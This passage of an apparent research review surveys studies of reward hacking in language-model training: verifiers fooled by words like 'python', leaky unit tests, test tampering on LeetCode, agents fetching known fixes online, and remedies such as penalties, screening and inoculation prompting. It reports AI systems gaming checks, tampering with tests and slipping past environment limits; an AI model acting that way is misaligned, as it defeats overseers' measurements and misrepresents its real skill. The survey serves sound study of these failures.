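| Qwen3-4B | Medical questions, Wong and colleagues | 22 to 23 points above baseline | Closed | No clear harm |
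| Four open models | CodeContests with loopholes described, Hu and colleagues | Rose in all four | Open | Unclear, since accuracy was near zero throughout |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b | Varied programming tasks, Yudelson and Ivanov | High, but varied by task | No skill test | Not measured |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | 26 types of loophole, EleutherAI | Low | No skill test after training | Not measured |

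## Training with partly wrong or mixed rewards

In experiments with a planted loophole, exploiting it usually earns reward on every problem. Outside such experiments, a verifier more often scores most answers correctly but certain kinds wrongly, or a model trains on a mix of sound and exploitable tasks. The model can then still learn some real skill. How much it learns depends largely on what it has to give up to trigger the errors.

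### A verifier that also rewards a chosen word

Egashira and colleagues studied this by training two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error to the verifier at a time and still measure the true reward. Each run lasted 500 steps and never repeated a problem.

Some of the altered verifiers accepted wrong answers, for example if the response contained the word "Certainly" or "python", or if the answer was within 10% of the correct one. Others rejected correct answers written in a common format, or made errors at random. After training, the researchers gave each model 500 new problems and scored the answers with the perfect verifier.

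| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

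Random errors and the rejected format mostly slowed learning, and the models still ended up near the baseline. Some runs, though, hadn't caught up by step 500. OLMo finished about 13 points behind when the verifier randomly rejected half of all correct answers. A verifier that rejected every answer written in English only delayed Qwen, which learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic.

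The runs that accepted near misses plateaued, because by about step 50 the verifier accepted almost everything the models wrote. In the "Certainly" runs, which also plateaued, the models opened with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly, but they earned the reward whether or not the result was right.

The word "python" caused a collapse because the models also wrote Python code for the sum, which was never run, and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found the same three outcomes when they repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, and again in a model with 32 billion parameters.

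The plateaus are cases of missed learning, but their size depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Untrained Qwen solved 20.6% of the problems at the temperature used in training and 53.3% at a lower one. The "Certainly" run achieved two thirds of the improvement that a correct verifier produced if the baseline is 20.6%, but only one third if it is 53.3%.

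The "python" runs ended with scores below either starting point, so these models may have lost skill. Qwen found the right answer to 4.0% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 86.2% before training. But nothing in the test discouraged the models from writing code, so the low scores may reflect a habit of inventing the code's output rather than an inability to do the math. Asking the trained models to answer without code would help separate these explanations.

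### Why one word is harmless and another isn't

The conditional advantage, which Egashira and colleagues use to predict these outcomes, measures whether answers containing a pattern tend to be better or worse than the model's other answers. To test it, they looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's answers. They then ran about 60 separate training runs, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing one particular phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

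| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two phrases come up naturally when a model adds numbers in order. Rewarding them encouraged the model to keep doing the sums, but no longer to get them right, so the true reward plateaued. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model rewarded for this phrase ended up repeating the instructions and never answering. "Let me verify" was also a bad sign, but rarer. The model dropped that phrase as it learned and did about as well as with a correct verifier.

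The verifier's error rate at the start is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues accepted only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned the reward, yet OLMo ended up worse than when both kinds counted. They suggest that the one-sided reward taught the model to overestimate or underestimate. The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier that ruined the other models did not harm it.

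### Tests that are wrong in a different way on each problem

The unit tests in common use also accept some wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how this affects learning. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data, and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python problems from MBPP. Five runs based the reward on the original tests, about three per problem, and five others used a larger set of about 105 per problem.

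The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. On 292 held-out problems scored with the larger test set, models trained on that larger set did only 0.20 points better than models trained on the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided beforehand that a loss below 1.5 points would be acceptable.

This is a direct test for missed learning, but neither group of models learned much. Both improved by less than three points on the held-out MBPP problems and by less than two on HumanEval. A loss of 0.75 points, which the data can't rule out, would be about a third of the whole improvement. The larger test set was also an imperfect baseline. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed it and found that only about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests or disagreements about conventions.

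The models also didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set stayed flat over 400 steps, and it didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the wrong programs looked like real attempts to solve the problem. Training did sometimes reinforce these mistakes. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the larger tests. But a mistake that the tests miss on one problem seldom helps with the next, which may be why the mistakes didn't become more common.

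In an experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), a model could pass every logic puzzle by listing answers instead of finding a general rule. Each puzzle describes several trains and states which ones go east. The model has to find a rule that explains this, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The flawed verifier checked only whether the model's answer sorted those particular trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passed. A stricter verifier renamed the trains first, which made the lists fail but not the general rules.

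Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the flawed verifier and one with the strict verifier, and recorded the proxy and true rewards throughout. With the flawed verifier, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The proxy reward then kept rising while the true reward levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

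Since only the verifier differed, the flawed check very probably caused the exploiting, although there was only one run of each kind. The effect on skill is less certain. An answer that lists the trains gets no true reward even if the model could have found the rule, so the plateau could mean that the model stopped using skill it had, failed to learn more, or both. Helff and colleagues didn't test whether the exploiting model could still find rules when given a reason to.

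In tests of finished models on the same puzzles, more than nine tenths of the exploits were on the harder half. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 mini solved 8% of the hardest puzzles and exploited none. At its highest setting, it solved 44% and exploited another 24%. These results fit the idea that models exploit puzzles they would otherwise fail, but they don't show how many of the exploited puzzles the model could have solved without an exploit.

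A comparison of two versions of Olmo suggests that exploits may not explain every drop in performance. Olmo 3 32B never exploited, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, did so 13 times. The newer version also solved only 81% of the 250 easiest puzzles, compared with 99% for the older one. But it exploited on only 2 of those puzzles, so exploits directly account for less than one point of the 18-point drop.

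### Random errors and unreliable judges

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found small losses at moderate error rates, consistent with Rad and colleagues' analysis of random errors. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of rollouts on the same problem. The average reward on validation problems was 0.49 before training and 0.89 after training with correct results. Compared with training on correct results, the loss was less than one point with 20% of the groups reversed and two points with 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and at 20% the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

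Reversing a whole group does limited damage because it changes each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

When the rewards of whole groups are reversed with probability $p = 0.1$, the average training signal still points in the right direction but is 80% as strong. Reversing the rewards of single rollouts changes which answers in the group look better than others, and this did more harm. With the same 10% chance of reversal, Qwen3-8B ended at 0.883 with whole-group errors and at 0.863 with single-rollout errors, though the latter had only two runs.

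Lv's experiment, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed the rewards for particular questions. Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. After training with 40% of the questions reversed, it scored only about four points lower than with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing. Training consistently favoured wrong answers on the reversed questions, but the model probably had no general way to recognise those questions, so at 40% what it learned from the others outweighed their effect.

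Wrong answers that resemble the model's own mistakes are more harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang, who replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of them lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The trained models were also less likely than the untrained one to find a correct answer when given several attempts, which is a sign of lost skill even though no exploit was involved.

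Language models that judge answers make systematic errors too. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write programs, using a judge's prediction of whether each program would pass its tests as the reward. The model's score peaked at 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.70 early in training and then fell to 0.65, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The final score was still well above the untrained model's 0.49, but part of that gain may come from learning to present code in the required format, so it isn't clear how much the model's programming improved. Plesner and colleagues trained only once with each judge and didn't identify what the smaller one was rewarding by mistake.

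### When random rewards seem to teach

Higher accuracy after training doesn't prove that the reward taught the skill. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Shao and others that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The model can't have learned which answers were right from random rewards, because they carry no information about that. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

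Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and others point to clipping, which limits how much a single training update can change the probability of an answer. They argue that clipping favours what the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems, so strengthening that habit would raise its score.

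Another group, led by Wu, suspects that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On a benchmark that the models can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. Random rewards may therefore have made it easier for Qwen to recall answers it had memorised.

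Chen and others reject the clipping explanation because they calculate that the effect is too small. They also found improvements in some models outside the Qwen family and attribute the gains to how strong a model is initially.

Contamination would explain why the gain largely vanished on a newer competition, but it doesn't easily explain gains in other model families. The studies also used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. In all three accounts, training brings out something the model already had. A model that exploits its reward could improve in the same way, and comparing its accuracy only with where it started would then make it look as if it had learned from the task. Gupta and Joshi recommend including a run with random rewards and testing on problems newer than the model.

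### Mixing flawed and sound rewards

If a model can exploit only part of its training, the rest may still improve the skill. Egashira and colleagues tested this by replacing the flawed verifier with a correct one on some training steps. When they used the correct verifier on every tenth step, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. In the "python" runs, that schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, but using the correct verifier on every second step prevented it.

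In most of these runs, the models kept using the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct work. Once every answer contains "Certainly", the flawed verifier gives all of them the same reward, so the steps that use it stop affecting the model. The remaining steps then teach arithmetic as usual. This can't work if correct answers have almost disappeared. At the 0.6% accuracy of the collapsed Qwen model, only about 2% of groups of four rollouts would contain a correct answer, so there would be very little to reinforce even with a perfect verifier.

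Making the exploit less reliable had a similar effect. When "python" earned the reward for a wrong answer only 80% of the time, Qwen started to collapse but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models didn't learn to exploit it. One likely reason is that Qwen can reach about 86% accuracy without the exploit, which earns more reward than an exploit that works 80% of the time but less than one that always works.

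How much sound reward a model needs may also depend on which problems receive it. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, which can make a model more confident in its mistakes. Providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers selected the problems that most needed them, but not when they chose the problems at random.

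Work that combines different rewards gives similar results. In a study by Agrawal, Liu and Huang, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when its whole reward came from another model that scored its reasoning steps. The small model did not exploit these scores when they were used only for groups of rollouts that had all failed the ordinary check. Such groups contain no correct answer for an exploit to compete with.

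Developers also mix programming tasks with training in good conduct. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught the open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution, a short set of written rules that included a ban on gaming evaluations. They then trained it for 50 steps on programming tasks that it could exploit. In some runs they added questions about the constitution, and the model's answers made up about a quarter of the text it produced in training. A language model judged whether the answers followed the rules.

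The added questions didn't reduce exploiting. Khursheed and colleagues measured exploiting on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so no honest solution can pass. They also tested the models on the original versions of these tasks, which have no contradiction.

Training on exploitable tasks alone raised scores on the original LiveCodeBench tasks (short programming problems) but lowered them on the original SWE-bench tasks (repairs to real software). With the constitution questions mixed in, one version of the model rose from 66% to 82% on LiveCodeBench, and another rose from 49% to 57% on SWE-bench. Adding ordinary chat requests produced no such rise.

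These results are evidence against a general loss of programming skill. The models may have scored lower on SWE-bench because they lost some skill at longer repairs, or because they had got used to looking for a shortcut. The higher scores are also hard to interpret, because the models could see the tests and may sometimes have written programs to fit them.

It is unclear why questions about conduct would improve programming when chat requests didn't. Khursheed and colleagues mention an improvement in only one of the two versions on each benchmark, and they ran each mixture three times per version, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. They also excluded one run that used only exploitable tasks because the model had stopped producing its usual reasoning on most turns. If the training caused that failure, the averages understate the harm.

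The experiment can't show whether the models learned less than they otherwise would have, because no run used the same tasks with the loopholes closed. All the programming tasks were exploitable, so the part of the mixture with sound rewards gave the models no programming practice. Egashira and colleagues' experiment with alternating verifiers is a closer test of whether practice with sound rewards protects a skill, though only for arithmetic.

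### What 58 studies have in common

Gupta and Joshi's review, from October 2026, sorts the results of 58 studies by the kind of error. It distinguishes random errors, errors that a model can learn to trigger, and systematic errors that a model can't exploit. The last kind causes a gradual or limited loss. This resolves some apparent contradictions. For example, Plesner and colleagues found that an imperfect verifier was good enough, while Zhu and Kang found that wrong answers were destructive, but they had studied different kinds of error.

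The evidence behind these conclusions is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. The dispute over random rewards makes the reliance on Qwen a serious weakness, since these models can improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several main results each come from a single run. Only seven studies tested defences against exploitable errors during training.

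Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects but not their size, because the studies used very different models and budgets. They searched by keyword and only for work in English. They found no training studies of agents on long tasks, a gap that Khursheed and colleagues' experiment began to fill a month later.

The review is hard to apply to the question of skill mainly because it classifies runs by their true reward, whether or not the loophole was still open. It describes both Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen models and Wu and Tang's Phi model as having collapsed, but only Wu and Tang measured accuracy after closing the loophole.

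## Does the skill return when exploiting stops paying?

If researchers close the loophole that a model has learned to exploit and then keep training the model, it can get reward only by doing the task. The speed at which its accuracy recovers is evidence about what happened to the skill. Recovery should be faster if the model can still do the task and only has to resume doing it than if it lost the skill, or never learned it, and has to learn it first.

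### What the speed of recovery would show

Two hypothetical models each solve 4% of problems just after the loophole closes. Model A attempts a real solution in only 10% of its rollouts but succeeds in 40% of those attempts. Model B always attempts one and succeeds 4% of the time. On any single problem, GRPO pushes A towards attempting real solutions about as strongly as it pushes B towards better ones. A should still recover much faster, because every problem reinforces the same change in A, which is to stop exploiting, while B has to learn many different solutions.

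Researchers can judge whether a recovery is fast only if they know how long the original model takes to learn the same problems without a loophole. If the original model takes 200 steps and the exploiting model catches up in 20, the exploiting model probably had most of the skill already. If both take about 200 steps, the exploiting model probably learned little of the skill while exploiting. If it takes much longer than the original, training may have destroyed some of the ability it started with.

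Recovery can also be slow simply because the model rarely attempts the task honestly. Suppose it tries honestly in one rollout in a thousand and succeeds in 15% of those attempts. With 256 rollouts per step, it produces a correct answer only about once every 26 steps, so training has almost nothing to reinforce even though the skill is intact. Researchers could check for this by measuring the success rate among honest attempts alone, which should be high from the start if the skill was only displaced.

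Khalifa and colleagues, Wong and colleagues, and Wu and Tang all tested ways to reduce exploiting, but they applied them before or at the start of reinforcement learning. None of them retrained a model that had already learned to exploit its reward and compared it with one that never had. Their results show how much learning the exploits prevented, but give only hints about whether the skill returns.

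Two earlier results come a little closer to answering this question. Qwen's arithmetic began to recover when the word "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, and the models that Wu and Tang trained tried tampering early on, without success, and soon stopped. In both cases the exploit was unreliable, so it may have been easier to abandon than one that had worked almost every time for hundreds of steps.

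### Penalties, warnings and cleaner data

Khalifa and colleagues tried four remedies on the Countdown-Code puzzles, using a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without a remedy, the model came to exploit in 85% of its sampled answers. All four remedies brought that rate below 20%, but their effects on the true reward differed widely.

The researchers cut the reward for exploits from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. With these penalties, the true reward recovered and kept rising throughout training. Exploits were easy to detect because a model can exploit this task only by editing something other than its answer, and comparing the files reveals the edit.

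Even the largest penalty left an exploit worth more than a failed attempt. But GRPO reinforces an exploit only if it earns more than the average of its group. In a group with three correct answers, two exploits and three failures, if each exploit earns 0.75, the average is 0.56 and training makes exploits more likely. If each earns 0.25, the average is 0.44 and training makes them less likely. This may be why larger penalties reduced exploiting more than smaller ones.

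The recovery under penalties suggests that the model still had much of the skill, or could learn it quickly. But an exploit never earned as much reward as a correct answer in these runs, so the habit had less chance to become entrenched than in a run without penalties.

Warning the model worked much less well. One version of the prompt told it not to change the checker and to use legitimate arithmetic, and the true reward settled near 40%. A stricter version added that any attempt to get around the checks would invalidate the solution, and the true reward fell to zero. Exploiting was also rare in that run, so most rollouts must have received no reward for their answers.

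The model under the stricter warning stopped cheating but solved no puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues don't explain why it solved none, though the exploits are an unlikely cause, since the warnings suppressed them faster than the penalties did. In a recovery test, too, if accuracy doesn't return, the cause may be the method used to stop the cheating.

The most effective remedy was to prevent the habit by removing the exploits from the fine-tuning data, which brought the true reward to about 0.78. The penalised runs ended lower, perhaps because their early exploits had replaced some practice of the skill. Filtering the data also requires a reliable check of correctness only once, before training, whereas a penalty requires a working detector throughout.

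The penalties also had some effect on other tasks. As the penalty increased, the share of exploits among programs that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. However, this doesn't show whether the model became a better programmer.

### A perfect detector on LeetCode

In the original LeetCode experiment with Qwen3-4B, the researchers also used a detector to flag suspected exploits. They tested penalizing the flagged exploits with a lower reward and leaving them out of the training update, a method called screening.

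With a detector that was always right, penalties reduced exploiting to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Screening was slightly less effective because it removed only incorrect programs that passed the tests. Correct programs that tampered with the tests stayed in the training data, so tampering continued to spread.

More surprisingly, both groups of models solved more loophole-free problems than the baseline models, which had trained without a loophole. The researchers suggest two explanations. The baseline models may have been doing something like tampering even though it earned them nothing, which would be hard to spot. Or exploiting may go together with poor reasoning, so that training against exploits also improves reasoning.

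Neither explanation fits the penalties well. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.5 points, plus 3 more if it passed the tests. The penalty for a detected exploit was also 3 points, which left it with 0.5, the same as an honest attempt that failed. With a perfect detector, the penalised models trained on practically the same rewards as the baseline, so the penalty gave them no additional reason to avoid tampering or to reason well.

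One remaining difference that could explain the result is the prompt, which named the checking function only in the version with the loophole. The result could also be due to chance. It was statistically significant, but the test compared average scores problem by problem, so it didn't fully account for variation between training runs, and there were only three runs per condition. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which covers the same coding task and the same kinds of remedy, describes the best results only as "comparable" to training without a loophole.

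The unprotected models learned much less, and removing the reward for exploits was enough to bring learning back to the baseline. The loss therefore came from rewarding the exploits, not from the mere presence of a loophole.

Inaccurate detectors reduced coding ability. The researchers flipped 10% or 30% of a perfect detector's labels at random. They also tried realistic detectors, including another language model whose accuracy fell to about 50% during training. Models trained with more accurate detectors generally became better programmers.

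Penalties prevented exploiting more reliably than screening did, but at the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When a detector wrongly flags a correct program, a penalty makes the model less likely to produce any of that program's code, including the good parts, while screening only discards the example.

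A detector that is right 90% of the time can still leave exploiting as the better strategy. It misses one exploit in ten, so an exploit earns 0.8 points on average. It also wrongly penalises one honest answer in ten, so if a model solves a share $s$ of its problems, an honest attempt earns

$$0.5 + 3s - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.2 + 3s.$$

Wong and colleagues calculate that honest attempts earn about 1.25 when the model solves 35% of its problems, clearly more than exploiting does. But the two strategies earn the same when it solves 20%, and below that exploiting earns more. A detector like this therefore protects least on hard problems, where the model has the most left to learn. With ten runs per condition, they found no remedy that fully stopped exploiting without some loss of performance.

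### Making exploits worth less than failures

To detect exploiting, Wu and Tang compared the model's internal activity on sentences about taking an illegitimate shortcut with its activity on similar sentences about doing the job properly. They used the difference to score how strongly each rollout resembled shortcut-taking. They then penalized rollouts that scored above their group's average, either by subtracting from the reward or by scaling it down.

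They also tested two alternatives. One suppressed the shortcut-related activity while the model generated rollouts, and the other penalised rollouts that another language model judged to be exploits. The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini-instruct. Exploit rates are measured on problems with the loophole, and solve rates on problems without it.

| Remedy during training | LeetCode exploit rate | LeetCode solved | HumanEval solved |
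|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Suppression during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 60.9% |
| Subtracting from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 58.9% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 61.2% |
| Multiplying the reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| Loophole-free baseline | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |

Multiplying the reward raised the LeetCode solve rate from 1.2% to 12.0%, closing about three quarters of the gap to the baseline. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same change raised it from 1.9% to 5.1%, closing about two thirds of the gap. The two rates in each comparison come from separate models trained from the same starting point, so the model that solved 1.2% of the problems didn't itself recover. The comparison shows that rewarding exploits caused most of the shortfall, but not what kind of harm it did.

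The size of the reduction explains much of the difference between the two ways of changing the reward. A successful exploit normally earned 3.5 points, and an honest program that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. If an exploit's shortcut score was one standard deviation above its group's average, subtraction reduced its reward to 1.5, still more than an honest failure earned, while multiplication reduced it to −1.6. When Wu and Tang halved the strength of the multiplication, the same exploit would have earned 0.94, again more than an honest failure, and the exploit rate was 84.0%.

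Suppressing the shortcut-related activity during generation didn't change the rewards. Any exploit the model still produced earned the full 3.5 points, so training kept reinforcing exploits.

Some remedies may also have held back learning directly. When Wu and Tang applied suppression during training without a loophole, Phi solved 12.6% of the LeetCode problems, versus 15.2% with no remedy, though they consider differences of this size to be within sampling error. Multiplying the reward in the same setting barely lowered the solve rate, to 15.0%. The remaining gap between 12.0% and 15.2% is therefore probably due mostly to continued exploiting.

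With the multiplied reward, Phi still used the exploit on a quarter of the problems but learned most of what the baseline did. This fits the finding from the arithmetic experiments that a model can keep improving if enough of its training rewards real work.

### Learning from examples full of exploits

Inoculation prompting leaves the exploits in the training data and, only during training, prompts the model to exploit. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward.

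Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a model not yet trained to follow instructions, on short Python problems from MBPP. Every training answer was an exploit that returned the value the visible test expected. For example, if the problem asked for the smallest prime divisor of a number and the test used 10, the answer simply returned 2. Some models were trained with only the problem in the prompt, and others with an added instruction to write code that passes only the given test.

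The researchers then removed the instruction and checked each new program against the visible test and two hidden ones. The inoculated models wrote more correct programs and fewer exploits than the models trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, they also wrote more correct programs than the original model. Training without an instruction and then asking for a general solution afterward worked less well than any of the four. When half of the training answers were correct solutions, models trained with any of the four instructions wrote more correct programs than the original model.

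Wichers and colleagues think the method works because the instruction already accounts for the exploits. If a model exploits when told to, it can match the training answers without changing how it responds to ordinary requests. They express this in a simple formula. Suppose that a model does something at rate $a$ under an ordinary prompt and at rate $b$ when given the instruction, and that the training answers do it at rate $t$. After inoculated training, the rate under an ordinary prompt is

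$$a + k(t - b),$$

where $k$ is how much of the change carries over from one prompt to the other.

For example, a model might write correct programs 40% of the time normally, but only 5% when told to exploit. If all the training answers are exploits, $t$ is zero for correct programs. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to stop writing correct programs. With inoculation and full carry-over ($k = 1$), the formula gives a drop in correct programs from 40% to only 35%, so most of the skill could survive training on data that contains no examples of it.

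The evidence for the formula is mixed. In a separate test of writing styles such as playfulness and brevity, $k$ was close to 1. But inoculation protected Qwen2-7B even though the formula predicts little protection for that model, since none of the instructions made it exploit before fine-tuning.

The models probably didn't learn to program from the exploits, since an answer that returns 2 contains nothing about finding prime divisors. Wichers and colleagues think Qwen2-7B instead learned to follow instructions and write correctly formatted code, which let it use programming skill it already had. Mixtral Instruct, which could already follow instructions, improved only slightly after training on the same kind of data, which supports this explanation.

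The results under reinforcement learning are weaker. In the original LeetCode experiment, some inoculated models exploited little once the instruction was removed, while others exploited almost as much as models trained without inoculation. The prompt that described the loophole explicitly reduced this exploiting the most, but it also harmed coding performance the most.

Inoculation controlled exploiting much better on Countdown-Code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited in nearly all rollouts during training and almost never after Khalifa and colleagues removed the instruction. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered, so inoculation preserved less of the skill than penalties did. A model can stop exploiting as soon as the prompt changes and still be worse at the task than it could have been.

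This is unsurprising given how the two kinds of training differ. In supervised fine-tuning, the instruction doesn't change the answers the model trains on, so if half of them are correct, the model still learns from that half. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own rollouts, and an instruction to exploit makes honest attempts rarer. Inoculation may stop exploiting from becoming a general habit, but it also gives the model less practice at the real task.

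Kohonen argues in a forum post that developers shouldn't use inoculation against reward hacking. Kohonen would reserve it for stopping a model from generalizing too broadly from flawed data, for example by becoming malicious in general after learning to write insecure code. Even that protection can be incomplete, since inoculated models in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) still misbehaved under some other prompts.

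Inoculation may also prevent exploiting less effectively when training runs longer. Wichers and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest this, and they trained their programming models for only about 50 to 200 steps.

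## Reports from large training runs

Most experiments with a planted loophole use small models and leave the loophole open throughout training. Developers who train coding agents for real use report on larger models and more realistic tasks. Their models find loopholes that nobody planted, and the developers then close them. Because the developers want a better model, they have little reason to keep training one that exploits loopholes just to see what happens to its skill.

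### Looking up the fix

Alibaba's Qwen team describes one such case in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Qwen3-Coder-Next is an open model with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. As part of its training, the team used reinforcement learning to teach one version of the model to fix bugs in real software projects. Working as an agent, this version ran commands, read the results and chose its next step, often for dozens of turns. Its reward depended on whether it completed the task.

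Programmers had already fixed many of these bugs, so the projects' later history contained the fixes. The team removed the usual traces of that history from the model's copies, but later in training the model found new ways to retrieve it, such as reconnecting its copy to the original project online. Cutting off internet access would have prevented this, but the team considered that unreasonable because agents also need the internet to install software and read documentation. Instead, the team blocked any command that combined a link to the project with a network tool, and told the model that the action wasn't allowed. After inspecting rollouts by hand, the team concluded that this had effectively eliminated the exploits.

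The team plotted the model's performance during training with and without the blocker. In the run with the blocker, which the team scored on SWE-bench Verified, the model's average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130. The team describes this as an emerging ability to work on long tasks. Without the blocker, the model learned to retrieve the correct fix with a variety of commands as it became more capable.

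It is plausible that one model learned to work through hard problems while the other learned to look up the answers, since a model that can fetch the fix can succeed without practising a repair that takes 130 turns. That would be missed learning, but the two panels can't prove it. Without the blocker, a score can include fixes that the model looked up, so neither a high score nor a difference between the curves reliably measures skill. To measure skill, the team would have to test both models on the same new tasks with every route to the fix closed.

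The number of turns is a poor substitute for such a test, because it can grow for other reasons. In *MACO-RL*, a separate project, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B on several kinds of task at once. Its average attempt grew from 47 steps to 62 on bug fixes and from 77 to 111 on tasks that asked for new features. On the new features, though, the model wrote about 35% less per step, so it produced slightly less text per attempt. Still, the number of turns grew more in the Qwen team's run, even though the reward penalised attempts that ran past a maximum number of turns.

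The finished Qwen3-Coder-Next solves about 71% of SWE-bench Verified with the later history removed. That score doesn't settle the question either, because the model combines what four specialised versions learned, and only one of them specialised in fixing bugs.

Leaks like this are common. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B to fix bugs, and the model obtained the original source code in four ways. The researchers hid the project history and blocked all network access except to approved services, the kind of step the Qwen team had rejected. The model still improved by 14.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified.

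In one of Zhang and colleagues' early runs, agents used leaked code in 12% of all rollouts on new features, but in 43% of those that earned a reward. So at most 29% of the rollouts earned a reward, and at most 16% did so without leaked code. A developer who looked only at the reward could have thought the model was almost twice as good as it was.

### GPU code that is too hard for the model

Models trained to write kernels for graphics chips also commonly exploit their reward. In a typical task, the model receives a working program written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must write kernels that compute the same result faster. The reward combines correctness and speed. Many researchers use KernelBench, a collection of 250 such tasks.

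*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with seven billion parameters often reused the PyTorch program it was supposed to replace and failed to learn, so the researchers switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B. When a model can't write a correct kernel, exploits are probably the only rollouts that get any reward. GRPO then reinforces them very strongly, as in the earlier example of a group with a single rewarded exploit.

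Using a stronger model doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, however. A correct kernel earned 0.3 points plus its speed relative to the PyTorch program. A copy of that program runs at the same speed, so it would earn about 1.3 points if it passed the checks. Before training, even the fastest kernels from QwQ-32B's successful attempts averaged only about 0.7 times that speed, which would earn about 1.0 points. An exploit could therefore earn more than a typical honest success.

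QwQ-32B found a less obvious shortcut. On tasks that combine several operations, it wrote kernels for the simple ones and left the computationally intensive ones to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving no reward to answers that relied on PyTorch's operations. With the stricter checks, the model improved a great deal on 100 new tasks.

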